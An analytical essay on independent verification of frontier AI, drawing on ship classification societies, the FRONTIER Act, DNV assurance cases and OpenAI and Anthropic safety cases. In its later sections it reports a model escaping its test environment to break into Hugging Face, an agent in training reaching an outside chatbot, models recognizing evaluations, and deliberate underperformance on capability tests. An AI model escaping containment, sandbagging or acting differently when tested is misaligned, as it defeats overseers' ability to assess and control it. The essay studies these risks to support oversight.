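Shipping has no comparable trial, but two wrecks show that a ship can have a valid certificate and still be close to breaking in half. The tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of fuel oil. It had switched classification societies in 1998, and its new society, Italy's RINA, had confirmed its class only weeks before the accident despite its corroded hull. In November 2002 the Prestige, classed by the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), broke up off northwest Spain and spilled about 60,000 tonnes. Neither wreck proves that a society was lenient with a paying client.

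The courts treated the two societies differently. French judges convicted RINA of a pollution offence, along with the oil company Total and others, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. The French courts didn't let RINA rely on the sovereign immunity of Malta, the Erika's flag state. Also in 2012, a federal appeals court in New York ruled against Spain in its suit over the Prestige, because Spain hadn't produced enough evidence that ABS was reckless. The court left open whether ABS owed Spain any duty at all.

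Earlier rulings had mostly protected the societies. In 1995 the House of Lords decided that a society owed no duty of care to the owners of cargo lost with a ship, even though its surveyor had let the ship sail with temporary repairs to a cracked hull. In 1993 an American appeals court rejected a shipowner's $264 million claim against ABS, noting that ABS had charged $85,000. No inspector can cover losses three thousand times its fee, so full liability might leave nobody willing to inspect. But if a society is never liable, its only reasons to be careful are its reputation and its recognition by governments.

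The European Union regulates classification societies but still lets shipowners choose and pay them. Regulation 391/2009 bars shipowners and shipbuilders from controlling a recognized society, and bars a society from depending substantially on a single company for its revenue. When a ship changes class, the old society must hand over the ship's file, and the new one can't issue certificates until the owner has dealt with overdue surveys and repairs. The European Commission assesses each society at least every two years and can fine it up to 5% of its relevant turnover.

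Port inspectors provide another check. Governments board foreign ships, detain the dangerous ones, and in Europe publish how often each classification society's ships fail inspection. Like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, these inspections make it less important who pays for the original survey. AI verifiers would need a similar check, but there are far fewer frontier models than ships, and it would be undesirable to wait for disasters to reveal which verifiers are unreliable.

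### What the law requires

The most detailed American bill is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its strictest tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and within seven days if it decides an earlier favorable finding no longer holds. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model.

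This improves on ordinary auditing, because the developer can't see a bad report first and bury it. But the IVO has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and nobody can measure either with much confidence. An IVO that wants to keep a client can therefore justify approving its model with optimistic estimates of benefits such as cures for cancer.

The bill also lets the developer choose its IVO. It requires the Commerce Department to write rules on conflicts of interest and to license only verifiers that have shown they are independent of the AI industry. Its section on IVOs has no equivalent of the European rule on changing class, though the department could add one.

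The bill's treatment of liability is harder to defend. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. An IVO would be immune if it was negligent, or if it deliberately helped to cause billions of dollars in damage but nobody was badly hurt. RINA had no such protection in France. The government could revoke the IVO's license if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored it. Losing a license would seriously harm a verifier's business, but it would not compensate the victims.

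*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as a single national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July and pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those eleven had reached the House floor. H.R. 9925 expires if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Even if it passes, developers could wait up to a year after the first suitable IVO is licensed before hiring one.

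A pilot that Connecticut enacted in spring 2026 lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. According to AI Frontiers, certification would help a company in court but not shield it completely. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have offered a shield from tort liability, but it failed this session. Virginia has ordered a study of IVOs. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires independent third-party audits. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* identifies that requirement as the main difference between the bill and the California and New York laws on frontier models.

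The fastest change is coming from a White House accord that six companies joined in September 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX in early December, and that the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. The companies will hire the auditors before the control standards are due in January, according to the deadline in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Some developers already have outside evaluators working inside the company, so the accord may change little for them.

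### DNV's own conflicts

DNV would face the same questions if it became a verifier of frontier AI, and it already faces some of them. It advises companies on AI, certifies them, and invests in start-ups that work on trust in AI. An assessor may be reluctant to fail a system that colleagues helped to design, or too quick to accept evidence from a testing tool if their employer owns part of the company that sells it.

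DNV has some safeguards against conflicts of interest. A foundation owns it, so no outside shareholders press for higher profits, although it still needs fees from the companies it inspects. A stricter rule applies when DNV certifies companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. Its accreditation requires it to follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which forbids certifiers to offer consultancy on management systems, and the Dutch accreditation body checks that it complies.

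That rule doesn't extend to assurance under DNV-RP-0671, which doesn't cover management systems. A client seeking that assurance has to rely on DNV's internal separation of advice from assessment and on the terms of its contract. The FRONTIER Act would help only partly. It would bar auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other for its annual compliance audits. This would stop DNV from auditing a developer it had invested in, but not from auditing one that bought its testing software from a company in which DNV held a stake.

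## DNV's assurance cases and frontier developers' safety cases compared

Frontier developers already write something like safety cases for their own models, and they mostly judge these themselves. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models escaped the closed environment where the company was testing its hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two months later, OpenAI took up the term "safety case". Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a frontier reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) shouldn't continue without structured safety documentation. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because unforeseen complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

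### What the developers write

OpenAI described its current procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A model moves from research to use by OpenAI's own staff, and then to release to customers. According to a Japanese account of the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), each move requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring. Alignment means training a model to behave as its developers intend, and OpenAI doesn't yet trust it to prevent harm by itself. Once staff use the model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop the training or hold back the release.

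OpenAI writes its own safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, and makes the decisions under it. The policy defines which capabilities count as dangerous. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began a rewrite in August after concluding that its coming Astra model might have reached the most serious level for hacking. A shipowner who rewrote the class rules while its ship was in dry dock would have trouble finding an insurer, though most of OpenAI's old text dated from 2023 and probably did need replacing.

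Anthropic publishes risk reports on particular dangers and has asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review some of them. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of a February report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and reviewed it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a revised version sent in March, METR judged that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument that AI that automates research poses very little catastrophic risk at the level of Opus 4.6. Having an outsider read the whole argument and publish an opinion on it is close to what DNV recommends, although METR had no power to reject either report.

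### Evaluators with inside access

Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would get access like that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) don't look narrow. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose these removals, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

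Anthropic's reason is plausible, but readers have to trust METR's judgment without being able to check it. A banker who relies on a class certificate doesn't see the surveyor's notes either, but can at least read the rules the surveyor applied.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has the widest brief. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months finding out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this arrangement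 looks a lot like contract work.

The fourth group, Transluce, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can read safety case documentation and the models' raw reasoning. They take no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves which of them can take part. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce can publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI can ask for redactions to the report, but the board's safety committee receives the full version.

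Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is the worst restriction, because OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Under these terms, an evaluator who found another such model could tell the board committee but not the public.

OpenAI's agreements also provide for disclosure periods, which can delay publication. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships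 with the groups. That answer fairly describes a pilot, but the arrangement falls short of the access Altman promised.

| | DNV's recommended practice | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the case covers | One AI-enabled system in one setting | A model and its safeguards, at each of three stages | Particular dangers from a model, such as sabotage |
| Who writes it | Whoever adopts the practice, often the developer or operator | OpenAI | Anthropic |
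| Who judges it | An outside assessor if a customer, insurer or regulator wants one; otherwise the developer may | OpenAI's leaders, with internal advice and a board committee over them; outside groups examine parts | Anthropic; METR reviews some reports and publishes its opinion |
| Against what standard | Acceptance criteria that the team works out for that system | OpenAI's own framework | Anthropic's own risk thresholds |
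| What triggers revision | A change to the system, a problem in service or new evidence | A move to the next stage, or an incident | A new model; Anthropic also revised a report between two METR reviews |
| What follows from a failed review | The claim loses its support; any penalty comes from a contract or the law | OpenAI can stop training or withhold release | Anthropic decides; METR can publish its disagreement |

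DNV's practice and the developers' procedures differ less over who judges the case than DNV's talk of independence suggests, since all of them allow authors to approve their own work. They differ more in what the case covers, because DNV's case concerns a known system doing a known job, and frontier developers have to make their cases without one.

### Two arguments for a frontier model

Researchers began adapting safety cases to frontier AI in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorted the possible arguments into four kinds: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would prevent it from doing so, it is trustworthy, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) described how developers and governments could use such cases. A template for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks appeared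 the same year. In 2025 Clymer and other colleagues published a worked example for safeguards against misuse. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assembled a library of reusable parts. In practice, developers have relied on two arguments, inability and sufficient safeguards.

A model that can't do something dangerous needs no safeguard against doing it. To argue that its model can't take over a company's network, for example, a developer first lists the ways an attack could go and the steps each one needs, such as finding a flaw, exploiting it and moving to other machines. It then tests the model on tasks that are easier than the real steps. If the model fails these tasks, it should fail the real steps too.

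An inability argument works only if the developer has tried hard to get the model's best performance, with good tools, extra training and many attempts, because someone else may try harder after release. The argument also fails if the list left out a route of attack, or if the model underperformed on purpose. Even a sound argument stops holding as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore can't make an inability argument about hacking for Astra, so it required stronger safeguards.

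A developer can also rely on a model's inability to cause harm without writing that argument down. Constantin reports that OpenAI had underestimated what the model that broke into Hugging Face could do, so nobody was monitoring it. In a written safety case, OpenAI would have had to state its assumption about the model's capabilities, and an assessor could then have asked for the evidence.

The second argument accepts that the model is dangerous and claims that the safeguards are good enough. The developer needs evidence that skilled attackers failed to get past the safeguards, that monitors catch harmful actions, and that someone can stop the model in time. One successful attack or a late alarm from a monitor may defeat the argument.

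OpenAI had a case of such late intervention on 20 September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training exploited a misconfigured address-lookup service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job kept running for about two and a half hours. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That alone wouldn't have helped much in September, because most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. More usefully, a job now stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

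Developers usually combine several safeguards, but these protect much less if one mistake can disable more than one of them. In an invented example, containment fails once in 100 attempts and monitoring misses one escape in 100. Both fail together once in 10,000 attempts if the failures are independent, but the rate could be close to one in 100 if they share a cause. The July break-in seems to have been a failure of this kind, because OpenAI underestimated a model and so trusted a weak barrier and left the monitoring off. An assessor should therefore spend less time counting safeguards and more time examining what they have in common.

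### No fixed use and no long record

In the fog example, the required range of 250 metres followed from the ferry's speed, the time it needed and the distance it had to keep. A general-purpose model has no route or top speed from which to derive such a number. One customer uses it to summarize contracts and another to run a chemistry laboratory, and some will use it in ways the developer has forbidden.

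Frontier developers also have little past experience to draw on. Surveyors know where tankers rust because they have seen it happen on thousands of ships. Lee and colleagues draw the same contrast with engineering in general, where designers work from a specification and can analyse known kinds of failure, whereas frontier developers train a model first and discover its capabilities afterwards. Developers do collect incidents, but a model may be obsolete before anyone has a year of experience with it.

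One reply is to write the case for each use instead of for the model. Lee and colleagues do this for a system that evaluates government tenders. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), mostly at the University of York, take a similar view in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case covers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity. An integrated case connects the technical evidence with the people and institutions around the system, and a grounded case follows established safety practice, including attention to context. They also cover frontier models, but make the models' dangerous capabilities part of a wider case about the whole system.

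This is the right answer for ordinary uses, and DNV's modules suit it well. A hospital could state what it needs from a model, test for that and assume nothing else. Its case then depends on the model staying the same, but Lee and colleagues point out that a model's supplier can update it without notice. In DNV's terms, the hospital's module relies on an assumption that nobody has guaranteed. A contract could fix that by requiring the supplier to give the hospital notice and a chance to retest.

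An assurance case for a specific use doesn't cover harm that occurs before the model is put to use, such as the July break-in, which happened during a test. A hospital's case also can't cover what a criminal does with the same model. The developer still has to make a case for the model itself, without assuming a particular use.

Another reply is to keep updating the case. Brundage and colleagues would combine deep periodic assessments with automated monitoring and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI doing some of this. When staff tried a model built for long tasks, they saw failures that its tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the monitoring and then restored limited access. This is a good way to learn from mistakes whose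 effects stay within the company, but it works less well for a danger that could be catastrophic the first time it appears. A developer has to stop earlier for that kind of danger, as OpenAI did in August, when it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was delaying its largest planned training run until it had more evidence of alignment.

Even an updated case leaves open how much evidence is enough. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, and competent assessors could disagree about whether a given set of safeguards does so. Some developers instead compare a model with a baseline, such as an existing system or what people can already do without the model, which at least gives the assessor something to measure. But if each release only has to be nearly as safe as the last, risk can rise for years while every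 case passes.

### Models that recognize a test

A boat detector gives the same output for the same image whether it is in a laboratory or on a ferry, but a frontier model may work out whether it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This isn't a rate of misbehaviour, and it doesn't by itself show that the model acted differently as a result. But Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that awareness of evaluation affects how models behave.

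The damage to the evidence can be large. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no sabotage. If the true rate of sabotage is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below that.

Suppose that the model suspected a test in 960 of the runs and, as a worst case, that those runs reveal nothing about how it behaves when it suspects nothing. That leaves 40 useful runs, and solving (1 − p)^40 = 0.05 gives a rate of about 7%. The same clean record now supports a claim more than twenty times weaker, and another 1,000 clean tests of the same kind would only lower the rate to about 4%. The rate would be higher still if the model also had suspicions that it never expressed.

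Tests built from real work are harder to recognize as tests. OpenAI replays records of sessions with Codex, its coding agent, to see how a new model would act, and it monitors all its frontier models when staff use them. In real use, a model is less likely to think it is being tested, but developers get this evidence only after the model has access to something it could damage. Test recognition also weakens an inability argument, since a model that recognizes a test of dangerous skills could deliberately fail it.

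### Confirmation bias and the independent challenger

Some safety engineers distrusted safety cases long before anyone wrote one for AI. Nancy Leveson of MIT argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook or explain away contrary evidence. She wanted engineers to try to show how the system could be unsafe instead.

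Her best example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the case, which had become a paperwork exercise, missed the danger largely because those involved assumed that an aircraft with some thirty years of service was safe anyway.

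Defenders of the method reply that the remedy is independent challenge, and the defeaters in Assurance 2.0 are meant to make a safety case's writers record their own doubts. They are mostly right, but the Nimrod case already had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave criticized QinetiQ for failing to do that job properly. An independent reviewer also has to look for problems and be able to find them.

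On the first count, the arrangements at OpenAI are promising. Apollo Research will test claims that a single good counterexample could disprove, such as that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Access is the weak point. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Nightingale's researchers, the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal, but the public might still never learn of an engineer's warning about a missed danger.
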